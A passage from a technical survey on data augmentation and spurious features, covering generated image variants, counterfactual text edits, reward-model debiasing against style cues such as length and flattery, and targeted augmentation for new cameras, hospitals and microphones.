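A network may also be slow to learn an image because its label is wrong. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 images in the example are mislabelled and all 100 are in the slow cluster of 300. With k = 5, the mislabelled images and their variants make up 500 of 2,200 images, which raises the share of wrong labels from 10% to 23%. The prompt contains the wrong label too. If a dog is labelled "cat" and the generator follows the original image, it produces more dogs labelled "cat".

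The theory assumes correct labels, and the TADA experiments don't test wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested USEFUL on CIFAR-10 with randomly changed labels, using Mixup throughout. Repeating the slow images once reduced the error from 7.20% to 6.64% with 10% of the labels changed, and from 9.26% to 8.88% with 20% changed. So a single repeat can still help, but Mixup itself greatly reduces memorisation of wrong labels, and four generated variants would amplify each mistake more than one repeat does.

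Clustering selected more useful images than simpler rules did. With k = 5, TADA's error on CIFAR-10 was 4.42% using clustering, 4.77% using the images with high loss and 4.87% using the misclassified images. These experiments used the ordinary labels, so they do not show whether clustering separates hard images from mislabelled ones.

### Variants that change the wrong thing

A variant helps only if the generator preserves the good feature and changes the noise. With k = 2 on CIFAR-10, 50 denoising steps gave the lowest error, 4.56%, compared with 4.94% for 10 steps and 4.99% for 100. Using more steps leaves less of the original noise but alters more of the image. Generating images from pure noise, guided only by the prompt, led to a higher error than training without generated images. *Diffusion Curriculum* (Liang, Bhardwaj and Zhou, 2025) likewise warns that text alone cannot keep generated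 images close enough to the originals and that the resulting images can harm the classifier.

Which details count as noise depends on the task. One TADA variant shows a bird in the same pose but with a differently coloured neck. The change is harmless if the label is "bird", but it could remove the good feature if the label is a species. On Flowers-102, a dataset of flower types, augmenting every image using the DiffuseMix method with the prompt "Autumn" raised the error from 8.55% to 8.92%. Augmenting only the slow images lowered it to 8.08%. Targeting may have helped partly because it altered fewer flowers.

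The generator can also add a spurious feature. The theory assumes that the noise in each variant is independent of the noise in the others and at right angles to the features. But all the variants of a class come from the same generator and prompt. In the example with k = 5, suppose that 600 of the 1,200 generated images show cows and one in five of those has the same artefact. If the artefact is as strong as the easy feature, those 120 images are enough for the network to learn it before memorising them. Real cows do not have the artefact, so it would be useless at test time.

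An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Augmentation via Diffusion Distillation, Adversarial Alignment, and Importance Reweighting*, point out that the difference between generated and real images is unknown and biases the classifier's gradients. *Decision Boundary-aware Generation for Long-tailed Learning* (2026) warns that images added to balance a dataset can introduce features from outside its distribution and lower accuracy. TADA's gains suggest that any such harm was smaller than the benefit on its test sets, which contain the same kinds of images as the training sets.

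### Tests on shifted data

The TADA experiments do not measure OOD generalisation, but Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition on Waterbirds. In this dataset of land and water birds, the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. On a test set with balanced backgrounds, repeating the slow images reduced a ResNet18's error by 5.8 percentage points, and SAM reduced it by 6.2. They report average error, not worst-group accuracy, so the gain for birds on the wrong background is unclear.

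If the slow cluster consists mainly of birds on the wrong background, repeating them makes the background less reliable. In the ideal case, where the cluster contains exactly those birds, one repeat lowers the background's reliability from 95% to about 90%. Generating new images with a diffusion model might work less well than repeating the images, because a model prompted for a photograph of a land bird could replace the water behind the bird with trees, removing the mismatch that makes the image useful. TADA has no step that prevents this, unlike methods that deliberately edit the background.

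Repeating the slow images also helped when the training and test data differed only in their class proportions. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had ten times as many training images as its smallest, it reduced the error on a balanced test set from 10.01% to 9.53%. Balancing the classes by repeating images from the small ones gave 9.77%, and both together gave 9.25%. Many of the slow images came from some of the larger classes, so more even class sizes do not fully explain the gain.

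In language models, generated variants have so far been less useful than plain repetition. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, fine-tuned small models on mathematics problems. They used an even smaller model to identify the hard problems, the 38% that it learned slowly. Repeating the hard problems improved accuracy, while repeating random ones made little difference and repeating easy ones reduced accuracy. New versions of the hard problems, written by a language model, helped less than exact repeats, though using both worked best. They found that only about half of the new versions still counted as hard.

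## Rewritten text: when removing a weak cue does not teach a better one

People often write extra training examples for text models to make a particular spurious feature less predictive. A common test task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Models often say yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first, so they infer "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". *When does data augmentation help generalization in NLP?* (Jha, 2020) describes an experiment by McCoy and colleagues that added generated sentence pairs to the training set. The share of pairs with complete word overlap rose from 1% to 10%, and the answer was yes for only half of these pairs, down from 90%. The model stopped relying on overlap and did well on sentences from another source. But it is hard to tell which of the changes to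 the training set helped, or whether a model that drops one spurious feature generally learns a good one instead.

### Empty fields and cows on sand

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) tested this with an artificial task in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* Each input is a sequence of ten numbers, labeled 1 if the good feature is present and 0 otherwise. The spurious feature is a 2 anywhere in the sequence. Of the 200,000 original training examples, half contain both features and half contain neither.

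Two kinds of counterexample separate the features. A spurious-only example contains the spurious feature but not the good one, like a photograph of a field with no cow. A good-only example contains just the good feature, like a photograph of a cow on sand. In language, spurious-only examples are usually easier to produce. A template can generate sentence pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning, whereas a person probably has to write pairs that have the same meaning but share few words.

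Jha and colleagues chose four good features of increasing difficulty. They measured difficulty as the number of bits needed to encode the labels using a network that learns to detect the feature. The more examples the network needs, the more bits this takes. "Hard to learn" here means complex, since none of these features is rare or faint.

| Good feature | Difficulty in bits |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 280 |
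| It begins with the same number twice | 80,000 |
| Its first and last numbers are equal | 120,000 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal, anywhere | 250,000 |

They trained 1,191 small recurrent networks with between 0 and 100,000 counterexamples of each kind. The test sequences used numbers that did not appear in training, so memorising particular pairs did not help.

Spurious-only examples made the networks much better at rejecting sequences with only the spurious feature, but had no significant overall effect on accuracy for sequences with only the good one. One reason, independent of the order of learning, is that if we add only empty fields to the cow photographs, the rule "a cow on grass" fits the training set as well as "a cow" does. To distinguish the two rules, the training set needs cows without grass, such as a cow on sand. With the hardest feature and at most ten good-only examples,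 no number of spurious-only examples improved accuracy on good-only sequences.

Whether the networks used the good feature also depended on how hard it was to learn. To see which features the networks used, Jha and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each feature and the predictions, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. With the easiest good feature, the networks used it alone even when sequences with both features outnumbered spurious-only ones by 10,000 to 1. With the hardest good feature and equal numbers of the two kinds of sequence, the predictions no longer depended on the 2, but they depended only weakly on the good feature unless the training set also had many good-only examples.

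Small numbers of counterexamples often did harm. Without them, the networks predicted 1 for sequences with a 2 and 0 for the rest. As the number of good-only examples rose to about 2,000, or 1% of the training set, accuracy on good-only sequences increased, but accuracy on sequences with neither feature stagnated or fell. The networks were apparently just predicting 1 more often whenever there was no 2. Someone who tested only good-only sequences would have missed this and seen steady progress. Accuracy rose on all four kinds of sequence only when there were more counterexamples.

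When about 1% of the training examples were good-only, adding spurious-only examples could also reduce accuracy. Jha and colleagues suspect that the networks then relied on particular pairs of numbers from the training set. This resembles noise memorisation in the patch model.

The earlier version of the study, which used sequences of five numbers, varied the size of the original training set from 100,000 to 10 million examples. In many cases, the number of counterexamples needed for a given error rate did not depend on that size. In the patch model too, learning a rare feature depends on the number of examples that contain it, not their share of the training set.

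### Edits that change the label

In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced another approach called counterfactual augmentation. People change as few words of an example as possible to make its label wrong, and the model trains on both versions with their correct labels. Suppose the first sentence says that a lady's two children are eating pizza. "The two children are eating something" follows from it, but "the two children are drinking something" does not. Any spurious feature that the edit leaves unchanged now appears once with each label, so nobody has to identify it.

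Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that the same happens to good features that the editor does not change. Changing "two" to "three" would also have made the sentence wrong, but "two" is in both versions, so this pair does not train a model to compare the numbers.

They show the effect in a linear model. Here is a version with three features. The label y is +1 or −1, and

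x₁ = 0.45y + noise, x₂ = 0.89y + noise, x₃ = y + noise,

where each noise term is independent with variance 1. The first two features are good and the third is spurious. The squared strengths of the good features, 0.2 and 0.8, add up to 1. With plentiful data, least squares gives each feature a weight of a third of its strength, so the model relies on x₃ the most.

If the edits change only x₁, each edited copy has the label −y, and x₁ shifts by −0.9y to match. The other two features still indicate the old label. In the combined training set, x₂ and x₃ are therefore uncorrelated with the label, and least squares sets both of their weights to zero, so the model uses neither the spurious feature nor the better of the two good ones.

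| Training set | Accuracy if x₃ becomes pure noise | Accuracy if x₃ indicates the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 76% | 50% |
| With edits to x₁ | 67% | 67% |
| With edits to x₂ | 81% | 81% |
| With edits to both good features | 84% | 84% |

Joshi and He consider the shift in the middle column, where partial edits do worse than none if the edited features hold less than half of the good features' total squared strength. Their paper gives a threshold of 0.77 instead of 0.5, but the proof leaves out the correlation between the two good features. In the last column, where the spurious feature becomes misleading, editing only the weaker good feature is still better than doing nothing.

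The harm also depends on what fraction of the training set is edited copies. In the table, it is half. If it is a tenth, the unedited features still agree with the label most of the time, and editing x₁ alone gives 77% accuracy in the middle column, slightly better than no edits.

The problem may be less severe for real sentences than in the linear model. The children's sentence is correct only if both the verb and the number match. A non-linear model can learn to check both, and the edited pair doesn't contradict this rule because neither sentence has the wrong number.

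### Training on one kind of edit and testing on others

Joshi and He tested this on a collection of human edits by Kaushik and colleagues. They sorted the edits by type, then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 700 original sentence pairs and 700 edits of one type. They compared this with a baseline fine-tuned on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table shows the average accuracy over five random subsets of the data.

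| Training set | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: numbers changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% | 66.8% |
| Edits that replace words | 81.8% | 74.0% | 72.4% | 68.8% |
| Edits that insert words | 71.1% | 79.0% | 68.2% | 57.8% |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.2% | 76.6% | 70.8% | 67.3% |

Inserting words shows the predicted harm most clearly, particularly on negation. Replacing words or phrases helped on all four tests. Replacing words had appeared to reduce accuracy on the other types of edit in the main experiment, but that experiment used a single subset, so the result seems to have depended on the sample.

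The harm also shrank when edits made up less of the training set, as in the linear calculation. With 700 edits among 7,000 examples, the model trained on insertions was as accurate on negation as the baseline, at 77.3%. In a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions, edits made up 7% of the training examples, and training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. These larger sets also had more ordinary examples, which could have taught the model the neglected features.

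Joshi and He measured OOD generalisation by testing on sentence pairs from a more varied collection. With the number of examples fixed at 1,400, accuracy rose as they included more types of edit. But edited data beat the same amount of ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Edits may also help stronger models less. BERT, an older language model, reached 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa reached 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also found that edited data had no advantage over similar amounts of ordinary data, and that it made models less robust on some difficult examples.

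Edits can also strengthen a spurious feature. Inserting "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, so negation predicted contradiction even better in the edited data than in the original. On sentences that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary training data to 55.7% with edited data.

*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) automates edits to try to make them more varied. It finds the words that most influence an existing classifier, uses a language model to replace them to fit a different label, and keeps the result if the classifier predicts that label. This improved OOD accuracy about as much as human edits did, or more. However, the method edits the words that the classifier already uses, so if the classifier has never learned to compare numbers, the method may never edit the numbers.

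### Reward models: better answers or better style

More recently, researchers have applied these ideas to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, one of which people preferred. The loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's and σ is the logistic function. This is the logistic loss from the earlier sections, applied to the difference in scores. Quality is the good feature, and length and formatting are typical spurious features, since preferred answers are often longer or contain more lists.

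Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add two kinds of pairs. For the first, a language model lists what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of these respects. For the second, they place two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie, since neither is any use there. The loss for a tie is

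−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest when the two scores are equal. (They print this term with the opposite sign, apparently a slip, since that would push the scores apart.)

A linear example shows the effect of each kind of pair. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of quality and length, both weights start at zero, and the preferred answer is one unit better and one unit longer. A gradient step on this pair increases both weights equally. A rewritten pair that differs only in quality increases only the weight on quality. A tied pair that differs only in length has no effect while the weight on length is zero, but reduces that weight once it is positive.

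Comparing answers in pairs also avoids part of the problem that Joshi and He describe. If a rewrite makes an answer less accurate but equally clear, clarity cancels out of Δ, so the pair does not make clarity look uninformative. The ties are riskier because two answers that differ in clarity get the same score under an unrelated question. A model that cannot judge relevance would learn from these ties that clarity doesn't matter.

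The method, called Crome, raised the accuracy of a model based on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs. An earlier augmentation method reached 82.5%. Most of Crome's gain came from the safety and reasoning questions. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 tests that change the wording but not the meaning, such as by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Every version that included ties or similar neutral pairs outperformed training on quality changes alone, so teaching the model about quality did not fully remove its reliance on style. Similarly, in the number sequences, removing a spurious feature did not reliably teach the good one.

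Srivastava and colleagues also prove that their quality-changing pairs let a regression recover the true reward, with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that each rewrite changes exactly one quality attribute and no spurious feature. A language model can only approximate such rewrites, because a more thorough answer is usually also longer.

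### Penalising one style at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, target known spurious features. They take the answer that people rejected and rewrite it to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more jargon-filled or formatted as a list. They then train the model to prefer the answer people chose over the rewrite. These rewrites resemble the spurious-only examples of Jha and colleagues, because they add a spurious feature to an answer that is still worse.

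They measured reliance on each style by comparing the models' choices with people's on pairs of answers that differed mainly in that style. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs before the additional training and 32.5% afterwards. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models liked lists about as much as people did, so penalising lists overcorrected. Average accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. This fits the pattern in the number sequences, where a network can drop a spurious feature without getting better at detecting the good one.

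*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find such biases automatically before building the same kind of pairs.

Style edits can also show which training examples to trust. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the preferred answer in a plainer style, measures how much its score advantage changes, and reduces the weight of the pairs where it changes most. It does not train on the rewrites. For a model with 4 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where style is a poor guide to quality, and stayed about the same on the easy part. The full gain came from updating the pairs' weights frequently during training. Calculating them only once, before training, lowered accuracy on the hard part to 38.5%. At that point the model has not yet started to rely on style, so the measurement cannot identify the pairs that will later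 increase that reliance.

Label-changing rewrites can also help when the test data comes from the same source as the training data. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) train small language models to decide whether a single answer meets a criterion, such as containing no invented facts. For each training answer, a larger model writes a version that should get the opposite verdict, and another model checks it. Training on these pairs along with the original task raised the average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, from 87.9 to 90.4. Because the training and test examples came from the same datasets, the gain could come from learning the criterion better or from learning features specific to those datasets.

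### Learning a feature and using it

The mutual information that Jha and colleagues measured shows which features affect a network's predictions. The pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used do much the same for reward models. Neither shows whether a network has learned a feature it does not use. Hermann and colleagues found that image networks had learned shape in this way. Joshi and He, Srivastava and colleagues, and Zangooei and colleagues rely mainly on accuracy, so the gains they report could come from learning a new feature or from giving more weight to one the pretrained model already had.

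This distinction is especially important for language models, because they learn many features in pretraining, before augmentation begins. Some researchers look inside reward models, but to change a trained model rather than to study augmentation. *SteerRM* (2026) uses pairs of identically worded answers, one formatted and one not, to isolate the effect of formatting on a reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts individual neurons linked to style, which improved accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was better. Applying such methods before and after training on rewritten answers could show whether the rewrites teach a model to recognise quality or only to ignore style.

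## Augmentation designed for new cameras, hospitals and recording sites

Most of the experiments so far tested networks on data from the training source or on shifts that the researchers created. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) tested augmentation on shifts that arise in practice. They trained networks on data from some wildlife cameras, hospitals and microphones and tested them on data from others.

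A wildlife camera stays in one place, so all of its photographs have almost the same background. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) explains that networks learn to associate a species with the vegetation and light at particular cameras, and that they do worse at new locations. Gao and colleagues show that randomising only part of the background is a better remedy than randomising all of it.

### Habitats and trees

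Gao and colleagues sort features, such as those in wildlife photographs, into four groups according to whether a feature varies between sites and whether it predicts the label across all sites.

| | Predicts the species at new cameras | Doesn't predict the species at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Similar at every camera | The animal's appearance | The direction the animal faces |
| Varies between cameras | Habitat, such as savanna or forest | Details such as the number of trees in view |

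Habitat is a good feature even though it is not part of the animal. African elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests, so the background helps identify an animal that is blurred, distant or half hidden.

The number of trees is a site-dependent spurious feature. It is independent of the species over the whole population of cameras, but the training set contains only a sample of them. If the only two cameras that recorded elephants both have a dead tree in view, the tree predicts elephants in the training set. Adding more cameras would weaken this correlation, but adding more photographs from the same cameras would not.

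Generic augmentations, such as flips, change only features like the direction an animal faces. Domain-invariant augmentations randomise everything that varies between sites, including habitat. Targeted augmentations randomise the spurious site-dependent features and preserve the good ones.

### An example with two cameras

Gao and colleagues compare these options in a linear model. Each site has a vector μ of attributes, which have mean zero and variance τ² across sites. An input from that site shows the attributes with added noise of variance σ². The label is β · μ plus a contribution from the animal, and β is zero for every spurious attribute. They assume unlimited data from each training site, so least squares learns the animal's contribution correctly whichever augmentation they use. The weights on the site-dependent features are

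w = (σ²I + M)⁻¹Mβ,

where M is the average of μμᵀ over the D training sites.

Suppose there are two attributes, habitat (+1 for savanna, −1 for forest) and colour tint (+1 for warm, −1 for cool). The label equals the habitat value, and σ² is 0.1. There are two training cameras, one in a savanna with a warm tint and one in a forest with a cool tint. Every entry of M is then 1, and the formula gives both features a weight of 0.48. In the training set, tint is a second noisy measurement of habitat, so averaging the two features reduces the noise. At a new savanna camera with a cool tint, the two features cancel and the model outputs zero.

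The table shows the mean squared error, assuming that new cameras have all four combinations of habitat and tint equally often.

| Augmentation | Weight on habitat | Weight on tint | Error, training cameras | Error, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or generic | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Randomise habitat and tint | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomise tint only | 0.91 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

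Randomising the tint gives a linear model the lowest possible error at new cameras, but it nearly doubles the error at the training cameras. An engineer who chose between augmentations using only the training cameras would therefore reject the one that works best at new cameras.

### Why fewer sites are enough

With D training sites, the weights can only be a combination of the D attribute vectors that the model has seen. If there are p attributes and D is smaller than p, part of β lies outside the space these vectors span, and the model cannot recover it. The vectors point in random directions, so on average they capture a share D/p of the squared length of β. This leads to Theorem 1, in which the error at new sites exceeds that of the best linear model by at least

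(τ²γ²‖β‖²/(1 + γ²)) (1 − D/p), where γ² = τ²/σ².

Generic augmentation does not change the site-dependent features, so it has the same lower bound. Randomising all of these features makes the excess error equal to the first factor, however many sites there are (Theorem 4).

Randomising only the spurious attributes forces their weights to zero. The model then has to learn only the part of β for the good attributes, and somewhat more sites than good attributes are enough to cover every direction. Adding sites makes the estimate more precise. With D sites, the excess error falls roughly in proportion to (log D)/D (Theorem 2).

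Suppose there are five good attributes and 500 spurious ones, as in the simulations by Gao and colleagues, with γ² = 10, τ² = 1 and ‖β‖ = 1. With 250 training sites, the excess error is at least 0.46 without augmentation, exactly 0.91 if the augmentation randomises all the attributes, and at most about 0.03 if it randomises only the spurious ones. Under these settings, the theorem that compares targeted augmentation with standard training (Theorem 3) applies only when there are about 240 to 311 training sites, but the simulations also showed a large gap between the two methods outside this range.

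Generic augmentation helped in simulations with only 5,000 examples in total. Without it, the models could memorise individual examples through features unrelated to the label or the site, much like noise memorisation in the patch model. Targeted augmentation still did much better than generic augmentation when there were fewer than 1,000 sites.

In this analysis, targeted augmentation works by making the spurious features uninformative, regardless of the order in which a model learns features. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the shifted rows of pixels remained informative but became harder to learn. The linear model learns the animal correctly in every case, so the analysis does not cover cases where a network stops learning about the animal because the background is enough to predict the label.

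### Pasted animals, recoloured slides and pasted birdsong

Gao and colleagues designed one targeted augmentation for each of three datasets.

iWildCam has 243 training cameras and 182 classes. The augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty photograph from a camera that has also recorded that species. This varies the details of the background but roughly preserves the habitat.

In **Camelyon17**, the network classifies small patches of lymph-node tissue by whether they contain a tumour. The training patches come from three hospitals. Stain colour differs between hospitals, and in the training set it also differs on average between patches with and without tumours. The augmentation estimates how much of each dye is present, changes these amounts slightly at random and converts the result back into an image. It doesn't change the shapes of the cells, which are good features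 even though they also vary between hospitals, because some hospitals treat more advanced cancers.

**BirdCalls** contains five-second recordings of 31 bird species, made by nine microphones for training and three others for testing. The augmentation pastes a bird's call into another recording from the same region, such as Hawaii, to preserve the sounds of local insects. It also randomly recolours the spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time, to imitate different microphone settings.

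The table shows results at the new sites. The score for cameras and birds is macro F1, which gives each class equal weight, and the score for tumours is accuracy.

| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| Mixup | 28.9 | 69.4 | 26.3 |
| CutMix | 28.4 | 60.9 | – |
| RandAugment | 33.3 | 75.3 | – |
| Random frequency filters | – | – | 31.8 |
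| LISA | 29.6 | 73.6 | 29.4 |
| DeepCORAL | 30.3 | 62.3 | 27.7 |
| IRM | 27.8 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

RandAugment applies randomly chosen changes to an image's colour and geometry. LISA mixes examples of the same class from different sites. DeepCORAL and IRM instead change the training objective to favour features that behave alike at every site.

Targeted augmentation did best on all three datasets, and the gain was largest for Camelyon17, which has the fewest training sites. Across network sizes, accuracy at new cameras usually rises with accuracy at the training cameras. Generic augmentations followed this trend, but targeted augmentation gave higher accuracy at new cameras than the trend predicts.

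Gao and colleagues also tested whether preserving the habitat matters by pasting animals onto backgrounds from any training camera, which lowered the score from 36.5 to 34.7. Pasting bird calls into recordings from any region lowered the score from 37.8 to 33.7. They did not run a similar test on the tumour slides.

These results support preserving habitat, but they don't fully match the linear theory. Under that theory, randomising all site-dependent features should be worse than no augmentation when data is plentiful, yet pasting animals onto any background raised the score from 30.2 to 34.7. The varied backgrounds may have made the network learn more about the animals themselves, as the gradient-descent account would predict. They may also have reduced memorisation, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

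### The benchmarks in 2026

Camelyon17 remains difficult for networks trained from scratch. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network trained with random flips as the only augmentation was 96.6% accurate on new patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% accurate on patches from the two held-out hospitals.

Targeted augmentation still helped when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions, but pretraining helped more. CLIP reached 96.0% on the test hospital without augmentation and 97.1% with recolouring. On iWildCam, it scored 43.5 without augmentation and 45.5 with pasted animals.

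Several studies from 2026 use Camelyon17 to evaluate pretrained models, so their results are not directly comparable with older ones. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) keeps the official hospital split but trains its classifiers on features from Phikon, a pretrained pathology model, so it does not present its results as a standard leaderboard entry. *PRISM* (2026) tests how well eight pathology models transfer between every pair of hospitals. It also notes that each hospital supplied only about ten slides, with most of the tumour patches on two or three of them. The test hospital has over 85,000 patches, but they come from few patients, so the large gain from recolouring may not be typical of other hospitals.

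Other researchers still look for methods that need less knowledge of the site. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) builds the differences between hospitals into the model, without assuming they are irrelevant to the label. Its method was the most accurate on held-out hospitals of those compared, all of which used the same small network.

New locations also remain a problem for wildlife cameras. *WildIng* (2026) finds that models based on CLIP often perform poorly in new regions when they rely on images alone. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* cites a study in Gabon in which a model reached 90% accuracy on 227 new camera stations, but says that almost any model is likely to lose some accuracy at a new site.

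Many current systems first locate the animal and then classify only that part of the photograph, which removes much of the background. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a large comparison in which this raised macro F1 by around 25%. Cropping removes most of the habitat along with the spurious details, but in that comparison the closer view and reduced background apparently helped more than losing the habitat information hurt.

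*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) questions whether new locations are the right test. Ecologists often run the same cameras for years, so they may care more about how well a model performs as conditions at those cameras change.

### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) explains the benefit of augmentation in terms of cause and effect. Suppose one hospital treats more serious cases and also uses a darker stain. Dark patches will then contain tumours more often, although the stain does not cause tumours. Preparing every slide again with a randomly chosen stain would remove this correlation. Deliberately changing one cause, independently of everything else, is called an intervention.

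Nobody can restain the slides in an existing dataset, but an augmentation can imitate restaining if altering the image has the same effect as altering the stain before the hospital scanned the slide. An augmentation that also blurred the cells would not meet this condition.

To choose an augmentation, Ilse and colleagues train a classifier to identify which site an augmented image came from. The less accurate this classifier is, the better the augmentation has hidden the differences between sites.

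This criterion may select a worse augmentation when some site-dependent features are good. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from every camera should hide the original camera better than using only cameras that recorded the same species, so the criterion would probably select it. But Gao and colleagues found that using backgrounds from every camera gave a lower score at new cameras.

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, need no information about sites. They assume that

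y = f(x) + ε(C) + noise,

where C is a hidden cause that also affects the input x. Standard training attributes some of the effect of C to x and therefore learns the wrong f. An augmentation g is outcome-invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input. Akbar and colleagues show that training on such copies is equivalent to training on data from a process in which someone had intervened on x.

For a linear model with Gaussian variables and unlimited data, they prove that this never takes the model further from the true f than standard training does (Theorem 3). It brings the model closer only if the augmentation changes x along directions that correlate with the hidden cause. The earlier example of adding noise only to the grass is similar.

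Akbar and colleagues therefore advise engineers to use such augmentations generously. But the theorem requires exact outcome invariance, which a large collection of image changes is unlikely to satisfy.

The theorem's standard also differs from accuracy at new cameras. Replacing the savanna behind an elephant with a forest does not change the species, so the true f ignores habitat. A model that uses habitat is therefore biased by this standard, even if it identifies more animals correctly. Whether a model should use habitat depends on which shifts an engineer expects. Ignoring habitat is safer if elephants might appear in Guatemala, but Gao and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for wild animals and that preparing for it reduces accuracy on realistic shifts.

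Akbar and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data, coloured handwritten digits and an optical device. The device shows nine-pixel images on a screen, and the task is to predict the voltage of a light sensor. A hidden variable controls two lamps, one affecting the camera that records the images and the other affecting the sensor. On an error scale where 0 means learning the image's true effect on the voltage and 0.5 is equivalent to assuming no effect, standard training averaged 0.83. Adding noise reduced this to 0.71, rotations and flips to 0.62, and randomly rearranging the pixels to 0.51. Combining all of them also gave 0.51, so even the best augmentations did only about as well as assuming no effect. These experiments support the theory, but none of them tests new cameras or hospitals.

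### Random changes that conflict with each other

RandAugment needs no knowledge of the site, and it achieved about half of the gain from targeted augmentation on iWildCam and 40% on Camelyon17. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, argue that random augmentation could do better if its changes did not interfere with each other. The "targeted" methods they compare it with choose changes automatically to optimise a loss, often by making the examples more difficult. These methods do not distinguish the habitat in a photo from the particular trees in it.

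Two altered copies of an image can push the same weight in opposite directions. Cho and Chunara trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 45 degrees, then trained it further on digits at a different angle. Accuracy on the first set fell to 92% when the angles differed by 30 degrees, and to 25% when they differed by 90. The share of weights that the two sets pushed in opposite directions also rose with the difference in angle. Random augmentation normally mixes different changes throughout training, so it probably causes less forgetting than training on one angle after another.

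To remedy this, they save the network's weights at regular intervals. After a set number of steps, they find the 80% of weights that have changed most since the last save and replace each with the average of its old and new values.

The networks were trained on one type of image or one location and tested on others. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Office-Home shows household objects in different styles, and VLCS combines four photograph collections. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs taken by cameras in different locations. The table shows the average accuracy.

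| Training | PACS | Office-Home | VLCS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.4% | 53.9% | 76.9% | 20.6% |
| RandAugment | 49.5% | 50.0% | 72.4% | 23.2% |
| RandAugment with averaged weights | 58.4% | 59.5% | 78.2% | 26.1% |
| Best automatically chosen changes | 56.1% | 54.3% | 77.4% | 24.4% |

RandAugment alone reduced accuracy on two of the four datasets, but with averaged weights it outperformed every other method on all four. This weakens the case for choosing difficult changes automatically, which also requires more computation.

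The results are weaker evidence that conflicts between changes caused the original problem, because averaging weights can improve generalisation for other reasons and the comparison does not include averaging without augmentation. The results also do not count against the approach of Gao and colleagues, since Cho and Chunara did not test augmentations that preserve habitat. The two approaches could be combined by averaging the weights of a network trained on images of pasted animals.

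### How much an engineer has to know

| Approach | Knowledge required |
|---|---|
| RandAugment with averaged weights | A list of changes that usually preserve the label |
| Outcome-invariant augmentation | Changes that leave the true outcome the same, at least one of which alters a spurious feature |
| Selection by Ilse and colleagues | The site of each example, and candidate changes that affect only site-dependent features |
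| Targeted augmentation by Gao and colleagues | Which site-dependent features are spurious and which are good, and a way to change them separately |

Targeted augmentation can also require extra data. Gao and colleagues pasted animals using outlines that other researchers had produced with automatic detectors. The bird recordings came with boxes that experts had drawn around each call.

Ordinary labels can sometimes replace expert knowledge. Gao and colleagues did not need to know the habitat at each camera, because the species it had recorded were a good enough guide. When they used approximate coordinates to paste animals only onto backgrounds from the same country, the score was 36.7, almost the same as the 36.5 from matching species. However, matching species does little for an animal that only one camera has recorded, because every new background comes from that camera.

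## Several spurious features at once

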